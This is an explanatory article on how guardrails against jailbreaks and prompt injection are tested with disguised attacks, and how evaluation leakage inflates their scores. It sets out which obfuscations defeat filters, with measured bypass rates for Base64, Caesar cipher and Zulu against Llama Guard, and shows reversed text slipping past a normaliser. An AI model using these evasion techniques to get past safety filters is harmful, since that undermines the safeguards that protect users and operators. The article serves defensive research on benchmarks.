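# Independent obfuscators in jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks

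## What a benchmark of disguised attacks measures

An independent obfuscator is a program that disguises attack texts to test an AI safety filter, written without using the filter's own code, tables or list of known disguises. These filters screen the text sent to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and software agents, for attempts to make the models misbehave. Attackers respond by encoding their text, swapping letters for look-alikes or writing it in another alphabet, so developers test filters on disguised attacks as well as plain ones. The team that built the filter may well produce these disguises itself.

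### Jailbreaks, injections and guardrails

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt with which a user tries to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that an application feeds the model its developer's instructions and outside text through a single channel, so text that should count as data can act as a command. In a direct injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In an indirect injection, a third party plants such instructions in something the model will process later, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user.

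Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a security organisation's list of risks for LLM applications, says it is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Simon Willison called that classification a mistake when an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy adopted it. For a benchmark, the label matters less than where the text enters and what counts as harm. A jailbreak arrives in the user's message and succeeds when the model produces forbidden content. Because an indirect injection arrives in a document or a tool's output, a filter that inspects only user messages will miss it. The harm may be an action, such as forwarding an email, that would be innocent if the user had asked for it.

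A guardrail is a deployed filter of this kind. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. Because it sits outside the model, an operator can add it to a model whose internals are inaccessible, and can replace it without retraining anything else. Many guardrails also check the model's replies.

### The path of one attack

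A test of a guardrail on disguised attacks has six parts. In a harmless example, the benchmark treats "Water the tomatoes" as a forbidden request. That sentence is the payload, the plain text before anyone disguises it. The obfuscator changes how the payload looks but keeps its meaning. For example, Base64, a standard way of writing any data with a set of 64 plain characters, turns the payload into "V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHRvbWF0b2Vz".

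This string reaches the defence. The normaliser, which turns disguised text back into plain text, recognises and decodes the encoding and passes on "Water the tomatoes". The detector, a classifier or rule that labels text as attack or benign, finds the forbidden request and blocks it, so the target model, the LLM under protection, never receives it. The scorer, the part of the benchmark that determines whether the attack succeeded, then records the attack as a failure.

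The obfuscator could also write the sentence backwards, as "seotamot eht retaW". A normaliser like the one Yang and colleagues describe first tries to decode Base64. It then translates the text if it is Zulu, and otherwise shifts every letter through the alphabet, one position at a time, until a language detector reports English. None of these steps reverses the order of letters, so the text goes through unchanged. The guardrail's detector finds none of the words it associates with the forbidden request, and the target model receives the text. A capable model can read backwards writing, and if it answers with advice on watering tomatoes, the scorer records a success. If it answers with nonsense, the attack has failed, even though the guardrail missed it.

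In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) present a small Russian and English guardrail without a normaliser. They instead train the detector on disguised attacks, adding 38,729 disguised examples to bring its training set to 464,092. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more cautious kind of "normalizer", which checks the actions that a software agent is about to take. When a command contains Base64, hexadecimal codes or suspiciously chopped-up strings, the system refers it to a human instead of trusting a decoded version. A defence can therefore include a list of known disguises as code that reverses them, as training examples or as patterns that raise an alarm. In all three cases, the list may match the one used to build the test.

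### Kinds of disguise, and why they work

Transforms that work on one principle form a family. The table gives the main families, with the tomato sentence again as the payload.

| Transform family | What it changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible encodings | Every character, by a fixed rule with an exact inverse | Base64, or each letter moved three places along the alphabet: "Zdwhu wkh wrpdwrhv" |
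| Look-alike and invisible characters | The character codes behind the text, while a human reader sees almost no difference | A Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a" in "Water" |
| Spelling and spacing changes | The outline of words, which stay legible | "W4ter the t0mat0es", "W.a.t.e.r" |
| Transliteration | The script, while the language stays the same | The Russian for the sentence in Latin letters: "Polei pomidory" |
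| Rewording | The words themselves | "Give the red fruit on the vines a drink" |

The families differ in how reversible they are. A decoder recovers Base64 text exactly. Reversing look-alike letters requires a table that maps each one to its original, and the result depends on the table's entries. Correcting misspellings takes guesswork. Rewording can't be reversed because nothing in the new sentence shows which words it replaced, so the detector has to recognize the attack in its reworded form.

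Taxonomies also group disguises differently. NIST classifies Base64 as an encoding but ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, as a character transformation, although both can be reversed exactly. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) puts Base64 in the same group as emojis, look-alike alphabets and languages with little training text. Whether a guardrail can be said to handle a "new family" of disguises therefore depends partly on which taxonomy is used.

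Disguise helps an attack when the guardrail and the target model react differently to the same text. NIST describes the underlying weakness in models as mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model can understand some texts that its safety training does not cover. A similar gap can exist between a guardrail and the larger model behind it. The guardrail responds to the surface form of the text, or at least to forms like those in its training data, while the larger model recovers the meaning.

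A filter can flag far fewer unsafe prompts when they are disguised. Yang and colleagues ran 1,879 unsafe prompts through Llama Guard, Meta's openly available filter model, which flagged 81.64% of them in plain English. When they translated such prompts into Zulu, it flagged 32.73%. It flagged 4.84% in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and 2.55% in Base64.

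But a disguise doesn't help the attacker if the target model can't understand it either. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a fairly small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions. Of the 139 conversations that used encoding or obfuscation, 13 (9.4%) succeeded. This was the lowest rate among their seven families of technique and not far above the 6.4% for requests that used no technique. The figure is rough because most conversations mixed several techniques. It is consistent with a small model failing to understand many of the disguises it receives, and stronger models would probably understand more.

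### What the scores count

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 disguised attacks and 900 benign texts. The guardrail flags 80 of the attacks and 45 of the benign texts. The remaining 20 attacks reach the target model, which refuses 3, fails to interpret 5 and complies with the other 12.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Attacks flagged ÷ all attacks | 80/100 = 80% | The guardrail |
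| False-positive rate | Benign texts flagged ÷ all benign texts | 45/900 = 5% | The guardrail |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.71 | The guardrail, on this mix of texts |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that achieve their aim ÷ all attacks | 12/100 = 12% | The whole system, target model included |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall, false-positive rate and F1 measure the detector alone if the guardrail has no normaliser. With a normaliser in front of the detector, they measure the two together, and either could have caused a missed attack. Separating their effects requires the normaliser's coverage, which is the share of disguised attacks it restores correctly.

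Oblakov and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels everything unsafe would have perfect recall on a set made up only of attacks, and seven of the nineteen groups of benchmarks in their comparison have no benign texts. Giarrusso and colleagues still treat recall as the more important figure, because a missed attack does harm while a false alarm only blocks a harmless prompt. That is reasonable for a system under constant attack, but less so for an ordinary chatbot, where nearly all the traffic is benign. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, a service with a million benign requests a day would reject about 18,000 of them.

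A test of disguised attacks needs to disguise its benign texts too. Otherwise a guardrail can get a perfect score by flagging anything that looks odd, and people sometimes type odd-looking text, for example by using the wrong keyboard layout. Oblakov and colleagues applied the same eight transforms to 450 benign requests as to their harmful ones. Their guardrail wrongly flagged 5.3% of the plain benign requests, 13.9% of the disguised ones, and 26.2% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

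F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, which depends on the proportion of attacks to benign texts in the test. If the benchmark above held 100 benign texts instead of 900, the same guardrail, with the same 5% false-positive rate, would have an F1 of 0.86 instead of 0.71. On XSafety, a public safety benchmark, Oblakov and colleagues recorded a nominal F1 of 96.0 out of 100 for a guardrail that flagged every benign item. Yang and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on this proportion, the square root of the product of recall and one minus the false-positive rate. F1 does penalise false alarms, through precision, so they go too far in writing that it fails to, but the size of the penalty depends on how many benign texts the benchmark includes.

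Attack success rate needs the most care because people use the term for two quantities. *SelfGrader* (2026) uses it only for attacks that get past both the guardrail and the target model, and separately reports the share that gets past the guardrail as the pass-guardrail rate. In the example, the attack success rate is 12% and the pass-guardrail rate is 20%. Yang and colleagues instead describe attack success rate as a measure of whether an attack bypasses the guardrail. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with models that control machines, uses separate names for the two quantities. Its bypass rate counts dangerous instructions that the guardrail lets through, and its hazard success rate counts those that end in actual harm. The hazard success rate is typically lower because a machine does not always succeed in carrying out its instructions.

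Guardrails that also inspect replies have a second detection figure. In its test with the model ChatGLM3-6B, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports detection of 0.931 from the prompt alone and 0.939 from the prompt or reply. Only the first figure bears directly on how well a defence recognises disguised input, because a guardrail could miss every disguise and still catch the plain-language reply.

### When one team writes both sides

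DecipherGuard shows how results on these benchmarks are usually produced. Yang and colleagues had found that Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu defeated Llama Guard. They added a layer to reverse each of the three, fine-tuned the detector on a small sample of jailbreak prompts from the attacks under study, and tested the combined system on those same attacks. Detection rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64, from 4.84% to 84.91% for the Caesar cipher and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu.

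The improvement is real for the three disguises tested, all of which earlier researchers had published and any attacker can use. Decoding cannot account for all of it, because a correct Base64 decoder only recovers the original prompt, and Llama Guard had flagged just 81.64% of the original prompts. The remaining gain presumably comes from the fine-tuning. The three percentages do not show how well the guardrail would handle a sentence written backwards. Yang and colleagues note that they tuned DecipherGuard to the attacks in their paper, and they leave other jailbreak methods to future work.

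When one team writes both the disguises and the method for removing them, a high score on disguised attacks shows that the method works on those disguises. A programmer learns roughly the same thing by testing a decoder on the output of its own encoder. Whether the score predicts anything about disguises that someone else chose depends on how much information passed between those who wrote the disguises and those who wrote the removal method, a problem known as evaluation leakage. Prediction is even harder when an attacker studies the defence before choosing a disguise. No published study appears to take as its main subject whether such scores predict performance on other people's disguises. The evidence is scattered in the caveats and held-out tests of papers that present guardrails, and in older work from other fields that faced the same problem.

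## How a shared obfuscator changes a defence's score

Evaluation leakage occurs when information passes between a defence and its test and makes the score differ from the defence's performance on attacks made without that information. When the defence and the test share an obfuscator, the leaked information is the list of transforms and their details, such as which Cyrillic letter replaces which Latin one. A developer can write decoders for the disguises in an existing benchmark, or create the benchmark by running the decoders in reverse. A shared substitution table is the most obvious route, but shared authors and habits can have a similar effect.

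Machine-learning researchers use "leakage" for errors that usually make a model look better than it is. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reviews that had found such errors in 329 papers across 17 fields. The most familiar error is an overlap between training and test data, which means the model has already seen some of the answers. Leakage also occurs when the test data do not come from the population that the claim is about. In one of their examples, researchers claimed that their model could predict gene mutations in new patients but tested it on new images of patients from the training data. A matched suite has the same flaw because it obfuscates new prompts with the transforms that the defence was built to reverse.

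A test on Base64 is therefore sound for a claim about Base64 and leaky for a claim about disguised attacks in general.

### Two errors that look similar

In *Baszta*, a report on a small Polish guardrail, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) encountered a shared obfuscator and two other problems that people easily confuse with it. The guardrail labels text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

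The guardrail's training data turned out to contain 899 of the 900 prompts in PL-Guard, a public Polish benchmark. The guardrail reached an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard, and the researchers discarded the result as memorisation. Comparing the training texts with the benchmark texts is enough to catch this error.

Something other than verbatim overlap can inflate a score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the benchmark BIPIA. At thresholds that flag 1% of benign texts, PIGuard catches 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark built around software agents. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks from that collection inside the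 longer outputs of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the attack strings in them. This is a reason to worry about obfuscators, because they determine the form of a text.

The other problem is that a developer may set a detector's threshold, the score at which it flags a text, on the test set. The developer can then pick the value that best suits those texts. In one comparison, Górski and colleagues did this and got an F1 of 0.707, averaged over the five categories, which they labelled an optimistic upper bound. When they set the thresholds on 172 prompts and tested on the other 348, they got 0.699. The difference is small here, but it can be larger. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets using AUC, a measure of how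 well a model ranks positives above negatives. Choosing among models by their test performance raised AUC by 0.040 on average. It is unclear whether that figure applies to text.

Checking for copied prompts, fixing thresholds in advance and splitting the disguised prompts at random do not correct for a shared obfuscator. A random split puts the same transforms on both sides. Roth describes a similar problem with data that change over time, where a random split mixes past and future and hides the change the model will face in use.

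A stricter procedure trains a detector on every collection of prompts but one and tests it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with a benchmark of 18 collections, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which ordinary splits gave AUCs several points higher than this procedure did. But if one obfuscator disguises every collection, the detector is still tested on transforms it saw in training. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a broader rule, which keeps test data out of feature design as well as training, model selection and threshold tuning. Designing features by hand is much like writing a normaliser's tables, so the rule would help if developers also applied it to transforms.

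### The size of the error

Three quantities determine how far a matched suite misleads. The first is *c*, the normaliser's coverage of real disguised attacks. The detector flags a share *d* of the restored attacks and a share *u* of those that stay disguised. True recall is the sum of the two contributions:

recall = *cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*

If a developer makes the suite by inverting the normaliser, the normaliser can undo every disguise in it. Coverage is then 1, the second term disappears and the suite reports *d*. Subtracting true recall from this gives the error:

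*d* − [*cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*] = (1 − *c*)(*d* − *u*)

Suppose attackers send 1,000 disguised attacks, with *c* = 0.6, *d* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.20. The normaliser restores 600 of them, and the detector flags 570 of those. It also flags 80 of the 400 that stay disguised, so it catches 650 in all and true recall is 0.65. The matched suite gives 0.95. An operator who relied on that score would expect 50 attacks to get through, when 350 would.

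| Coverage *c* | Detection on restored text *d* | Detection on unrestored text *u* | Matched suite reports | True recall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.650 | +0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.875 | +0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.890 | +0.060 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.966 | −0.016 |

All four defences get the same score, so readers cannot infer *c* or *u* from it. The low value of *u* in the first two rows is, if anything, too low for some guardrails, since Llama Guard did poorly on Base64.

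A developer can even raise a matched score by removing protection. If a normaliser has ten decoders and one of them often garbles its output, deleting that decoder also deletes its transform from the suite. The average over the other nine is higher, although the guardrail now handles one fewer disguise.

The formula assumes that the detector does equally well on restored text in the suite and in real attacks, which requires similar payloads. *u* is an average over the disguises attackers currently use, so it changes when their habits change. The formula also counts partly restored text as unrestored, although the detector may catch it more often than fully disguised text.

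Coverage can also be below 1 on a matched suite, because some transforms have no unique inverse. Leetspeak, for example, replaces letters with digits that resemble them. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a leetspeak table that turns both "i" and "l" into "1", so "fail" and "fall" both become "f411", and no table can reliably recover the original word. If coverage on the matched suite is *m* instead of 1, and *d* and *u* stay the same, the error becomes (*m* − *c*)(*d* − *u*).

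### When unrestored text is easier to catch

The last row of the table has a negative error, so the matched suite understates the defence. This happens whenever *u* exceeds *d*. A real filter comes close to the value of *u* in that row.

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter flags any text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, without decoding it. Tokens are the chunks of characters in which language models process text. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in its training text, so a common word usually gets its own token. Encoded text contains few of those strings and breaks into more and shorter tokens. In their example, which uses GPT-4o's tokeniser, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters each. After a Caesar cipher, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters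 each, which is below the threshold of 2.92 for that tokeniser.

They applied five transforms (Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversal and leetspeak) to about 20,000 English prompts. With each of four tokenisers, the filter distinguished disguised text from plain text with at least 99.1% accuracy for every transform. They set the threshold on the same texts that they scored, but a single threshold can overfit some 120,000 texts only slightly. The choice of transforms matters more, since all five break up ordinary words. Rewording leaves ordinary words in place, so this filter probably wouldn't flag it.

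Suppose a guardrail decodes what it can, checks the restored text for harmful requests, and blocks any remaining text that fails the characters-per-token test. With *u* = 0.99, *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.95, true recall is 0.966 and the matched suite's score is 1.6 percentage points too low. If *d* is only 0.80, about Llama Guard's recall on plain unsafe prompts, true recall is 0.876 and the suite's score is 7.6 points too low. Each new decoder would then reduce recall, because it would move attacks from a check that catches 99% of them to one that catches 80%.

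A developer might still want the decoders for the sake of benign users, because the filter labels text as obfuscated whether or not it is harmful. Zychlinski and Kainan's test prompts include instructions about the video game Dota 2, and their test counts flagging the encoded versions as correct, though in a guardrail this would be a false alarm. They also found that the filter had trouble telling obfuscated prompts from ordinary Chinese and Arabic, and they added a second tokeniser to separate the scripts. A defence with a high *u* may therefore be blocking nearly everything unusual.

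### A partly closed loop

Górski and colleagues are unusually candid about running a matched test. Their guardrail had done badly on hateful Polish sentences with spaces inserted into words, so they added a normaliser, which they call a canonicalizer. It replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, closes up spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated characters and reverses leetspeak. They then used six methods to disguise the 520 prompts in Gadzi Język, a Polish benchmark that contains only harmful requests.

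They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which was 0.496 on the undisguised prompts. They also report the flip rate, the share of label decisions that change when a prompt is disguised. A lower flip rate is better.

| Attack | Macro F1 without canonicalizer | Macro F1 with it | Flip rate without | Flip rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
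| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 0.146 | 0.030 |
| Removed accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 0.124 | 0.078 |
| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 0.087 | 0.030 |

With five labels for each of the 520 prompts, the guardrail makes 2,600 decisions per attack. On average, the disguises changed about 230 of them without the canonicalizer and about 80 with it. For look-alike letters, which it replaces using a table, the canonicalizer restored every original decision. Some decisions still flipped under leetspeak, spaces and repetition, so it does not fully undo even the disguises it targets.

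The canonicalizer is designed not to restore removed accents, because that would take guesswork and the guardrail already performs well without them. That row therefore shows no gain. The mean gain of 0.069 depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Repeated characters account for more than two-fifths of the total improvement, and without that row the mean gain drops to 0.047. Adding more disguises that the canonicalizer cannot reverse would pull the mean closer to zero.

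Górski and colleagues' test was careful by the usual checks. They found no exact copies of the 520 prompts in their training data and took the thresholds from a different set of texts, although they had used the benchmark to choose their model. But the transforms still leaked, because they had written both the disguises and the canonicalizer and had used three of the six attacks (look-alike letters, leetspeak and removed accents) to create variants of the training texts.

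That second form of sharing would tend to raise *u*, because the guardrail has learned to recognise some disguises without decoding them. Without the canonicalizer, macro F1 averages 0.46 on the three attacks from training and 0.35 on inserted spaces and repeated characters. Some of that gap may reflect how much each attack damages the text.

Górski and colleagues call the measurement a "partly closed loop". They say it shows that the defence works on kinds of obfuscation they can generate themselves, but not that it works against an attacker who adapts to it. Later in the same report, they call the canonicalizer the study's "genuine, generalising improvement", in contrast to changes to the model that had not helped consistently on four outside benchmarks. Their earlier caveat fits the evidence better, because they give no results for the canonicalizer on those four benchmarks, even though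 one of them, HateCheck-PL, contains spelling disguises that other people wrote.

### What a matched suite is good for

A matched suite makes a good regression test, which programmers rerun after each change to check that the code still works as intended. The simplest version disguises a payload, passes it through the normaliser and compares the result with the original. It needs no detector, and a failure points either to a bug or to a transform with no unique inverse. A developer could start by looking at the leftover flips on leetspeak in *Baszta*.

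Researchers who work on inverse problems, which involve inferring a hidden cause from its measured effects, have long debated the same practice. They often test a method by simulating measurements from a known cause and checking whether the method recovers it. Using one mathematical model for both the simulation and the recovery is called an "inverse crime". The term comes from a textbook by David Colton and Rainer Kress, who insist that the simulation should have "no connection" to the method under test. In the benchmarks discussed here, the obfuscator corresponds to the simulation and the normaliser to the method. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which reconstructs objects from the waves they scatter, follows a version of this advice by testing on data from less precise simulations than the one that produced its training data.

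Wirgin (2004) argues in *The inverse crime* that such tests are not always trivial. One of his examples is locating a mirror from the wave it reflects. Mirrors spaced half a wavelength apart produce the same reflection, so the answer is ambiguous even with the same model on both sides. The test exposes that ambiguity, and a second measurement at another frequency resolves it. A round trip through leetspeak would likewise expose the problem with "f411".

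Wirgin also shows that a mismatch between the two models can cause large errors, so anyone who wants an accurate answer should use the model that produced the data. The same is true of normalisers, but the attacker chooses that model, not the guardrail's developer.

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of the body with electrical measurements, sensibly calls data from the same model "a natural first test" and recommends an independent model for the next stage.

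Matched tests can also support some comparisons. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its experiments arguably commit the inverse crime, but argues that its ranking of training methods should still hold because everything else stays the same. The same reasoning can work for two guardrail detectors that share a normaliser, and so have the same coverage, provided that the one that does better on restored text does not do much worse on text the normaliser fails to restore.

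It fails when the normalisers differ and each faces its own matched suite. The defence in the first row of the table of errors has a reported recall of 0.95 and a true recall of 0.65. A rival with *d* = 0.90, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.20 would have a lower reported recall, 0.90, but a higher true recall, 0.83.

A matched suite with full coverage gives a usable estimate of *d*. Running the guardrail on disguised text with the normaliser switched off gives an estimate of *u*, at least for those transforms. A developer who has both can work out how much coverage a target recall requires. With *d* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.20, a recall of 0.90 requires the normaliser to restore about 93% of real disguised attacks. The developer can measure whether it does so only on disguises that did not come from the normaliser's own list.

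## What "independent" can mean: code, tables, transform families, authors and data

A test suite can avoid copying the normaliser's list and still share a good deal with the defence. Both may contain the same table of look-alike letters even if they have no code in common, and the teams that wrote them may have learned their obfuscation methods from the same paper without ever meeting. Calling a suite independent therefore means little without specifying what is separate. The five main candidates are code, tables, transform families, authors and data.

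| What is separate | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Shared bugs, and disguises that come from running a decoder backwards | The same transforms with the same settings |
| Parameters and character tables | An exact match between the test's substitutions and the ones the defence knows | The same kinds of disguise |
| Transform families | Disguises that work on a principle the defence already handles | A choice of new families by someone who may know the old ones |
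| Authors who have not seen the defence | Choices that depend on knowing what the defence handles | Common reading, public tools and similar habits |
| Training data and generating models | Attack texts the detector has already seen, and disguises from a model that also helped build the defence | Transforms that both sides know from elsewhere |

A suite can be independent in any one of these ways without the others. If outside testers download the defence's own obfuscator, their suite has separate authors but the same code, tables and transform families. A developer who rewrites the obfuscator from scratch using the old list of transforms produces separate code, but little else in the suite is independent.

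The value of each kind of separation depends on the transform. A public standard fixes the output of Base64, so any two correct encoders turn "Water the tomatoes" into the same string, and separate code makes no difference to the test. DecipherGuard tries every Caesar cipher shift, so a tester gains nothing against it by choosing an unusual one. The table matters a great deal for look-alike letters, because a normaliser can replace only the characters listed in its own table.

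Separate families are harder to establish because taxonomies group transforms differently. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt-injection attacks, puts leetspeak, spacing changes, look-alike letters, invisible characters and ASCII art under a single technique, "character perturbation". By that classification, leetspeak is not a new family for a defence that already replaces look-alike letters. But a table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones will leave "W4ter" unchanged. Once the suite is final, a tester can settle such cases by running the normaliser on each new transform to see whether its existing steps undo it. There is no equally simple check for a detector that learned its disguises from training examples.

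### Why separate code is not enough

Teachers of programming face a similar problem when students disguise copied work. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, reduces each program to a sequence of structural elements, such as the start of a loop, and looks for long matching runs in pairs of programs. Restructuring a copied program breaks these runs into pieces too short to count. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents Nocte, a normaliser that makes a copy and its original look alike again by putting every program into a standard form before JPlag compares them. For example, it turns each "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop.

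One of the tests used refactoring, which means restructuring a program without changing what it does. Maisch and colleagues generated these attacks with Spoon, a library that edits source code, while Nocte works on a graph of the program. They stress that they built the attacks and Nocte independently, with different technologies. They also acknowledge that the attacks "conceptually map" to Nocte's counter-transformations and include only changes that Nocte can address. The list of attacks closely matches the list of counter-transformations.

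| Change made by the attack | Corresponding step in Nocte |
|---|---|
| Wraps a value in an optional container | Takes the value out of the container |
| Stores an expression in a new variable | Puts the expression back where the program uses it |
| Moves constants into a separate class | Moves each constant back to the only class that uses it |
| Swaps the branches of an if-else and inverts the condition | Swaps the branches back |
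| Adds methods that return a field | Removes methods that only return a field or constant |
| Inserts methods and constructors | Removes empty ones and ones that only raise an error |

On these attacks, the median similarity between a disguised copy and its original was 76 to 92 percentage points higher than between unrelated programs, depending on the dataset. With the better of two rival methods, the difference was 23 to 39 points.

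Maisch and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to disguise student programs, producing 240 copies. They found no clear separation with any method for these copies. They compared JPlag with and without Nocte using Cliff's delta, which is 1 when every score in one group exceeds every score in the other and 0 when neither group tends to be higher. The delta for Nocte's improvement was 0.96 to 1 on the refactoring attacks and 0.04 to 0.09 on GPT-4's disguises.

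The contrast overstates how much the choice of transforms matters, because GPT-4's disguises were also weaker. On one dataset, JPlag without Nocte gave GPT-4's copies a median similarity of 60.8% to their originals, against 18.2% for the refactored copies, so there was less similarity for Nocte to restore. GPT-4 also sometimes changes what a program does, so not every output is a valid disguise. But Maisch and colleagues inspected the outputs and found changes that Nocte doesn't cover, including different loop structures, different algorithms and calls to library functions. They say they could easily add the loop changes to Nocte's list. A copy that uses a different algorithm is closer to the reworded tomato sentence, because no fixed rule can recover the original.

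Separate code had some value in the refactoring test. If Nocte had a bug that garbled certain loops, an attack made by running Nocte's own rules in reverse might share the bug and hide it, whereas Spoon's output would probably expose it. The result is therefore good evidence that Nocte's fourteen transformations work as intended, but much weaker evidence about restructuring in general.

A third attack shows that independence has to hold in both directions. In 2020, other researchers published a method of inserting useless statements into copied programs, well before Nocte existed, so they could not have seen it. Nocte handled the attack very well, with a separation of 80 to 99 points, but so did an earlier defence from the same research group, which had targeted that attack. Nocte's designers had certainly seen the attack too. The same is true of Base64 and DecipherGuard. A suite of published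 disguises is therefore independent only of defences whose developers did not design for those disguises, which is hard to show when the disguises are well known.

### An overlap audit

An overlap audit lists the transforms used in the defence and those used in the test, then marks the ones that appear in both. It repeats the comparison for settings, authors and data. Oblakov and colleagues disclose enough to audit HiveTraceGuard-Pro this way. The guardrail has no normaliser, so its only transforms are those in its training data.

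Training and the test each use eight transforms, five of which are in both. Leetspeak, invisible characters and phonetic spelling appear only in training. Lower case, upper case and informal rewriting appear only in the test. The table gives the results for Russian requests, with about 345 harmful and 450 benign requests in each row.

| Transform in the test | Training examples | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged |
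|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Random capitals | 6,163 | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Inserted symbols | 6,474 | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | 6,299 | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Transliteration into Latin letters | 3,566 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 3,548 | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | 0 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All upper case | 0 | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | 0 | 30.7% | 10.7% |

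The guardrail missed an average of 11.3% of harmful requests under the five transforms it trained with and 14.1% under the three new ones. The second average depends almost entirely on which new transforms Oblakov and colleagues included. Without informal rewriting, it falls to 5.8%, which makes the guardrail appear to do better on new transforms than on familiar ones.

The two case changes are too easy to test generalisation, since a held-out transform can do that only if it causes trouble for a detector that hasn't learned it. Putting the requests in lower case made the guardrail miss only about two more of the 345 harmful ones. Neither change belongs to a new family either, because the random capitals in training had already exposed the detector to letters in unexpected cases. Upper case does cause false positives, as the guardrail flagged 17.3% of benign requests in capitals.

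Informal rewriting is a harder test, but its 30.7% is difficult to interpret. The guardrail may fail because it never trained on such text, or informal rewriting may be hard even for a guardrail that did. Separating the two explanations requires testing the same transform with different training. Oblakov and colleagues did this for the wrong keyboard layout on an earlier version of the guardrail. When they removed that transform from training, the guardrail missed 62.6% of harmful requests typed in the wrong layout, up from 35.7%.

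### When the tables differ

The wrong-layout transform imitates someone who types Russian while the keyboard is set to English. It appears in both lists, so anyone comparing only names would count it as shared. But for a time, the training and test versions used different tables. The test table left five Cyrillic letters (б, ж, х, ъ and ю) unchanged, while the training table turned them into punctuation marks.

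That version of the guardrail missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the wrong layout. Oblakov and colleagues changed the training table to match the test table and later adjusted the mix of disguised examples, and the released version missed 12.5%. They point out that the versions differ in more than the table, so the figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. Still, a mismatch in a few characters may have undone much of the benefit of training on the transform.

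It would also have been better to correct the test's table than to change the training table. On a standard Russian keyboard, those five letters share keys with English punctuation marks. Someone who tries to type "хлеб" (bread) with the keyboard set to English gets "[kt,", but the test's table gives "хktб". The original training table thus seems closer to what people actually type. Changing it improved the test score but could have made the guardrail worse on real typing errors. Keeping a second, separate table would have shown how sensitive the guardrail is to such details.

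### Overlap in the attack texts

A benchmark built by a different group can still overlap with a guardrail's training data. Oblakov and colleagues found that 10.0% of the attack set in S-Eval, another group's public benchmark, overlapped with the data they had used to train their guardrail. All of the overlap was in one category, whose publicly available jailbreak templates appeared word for word in the training data. The guardrail caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category. When they removed the whole category from the attack set, recall fell from 80.6% to 78.4%.

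The effect is small here, but their scan could not find every kind of overlap. It compares word sequences within one language, so a training request in Latin transliteration will not match the same request in Cyrillic in the test. This limitation matters especially for disguised suites. Oblakov and colleagues made some disguised training examples from items in the source of their Russian prompt-injection benchmark. To find such overlap, an auditor would have to compare the original, undisguised payloads.

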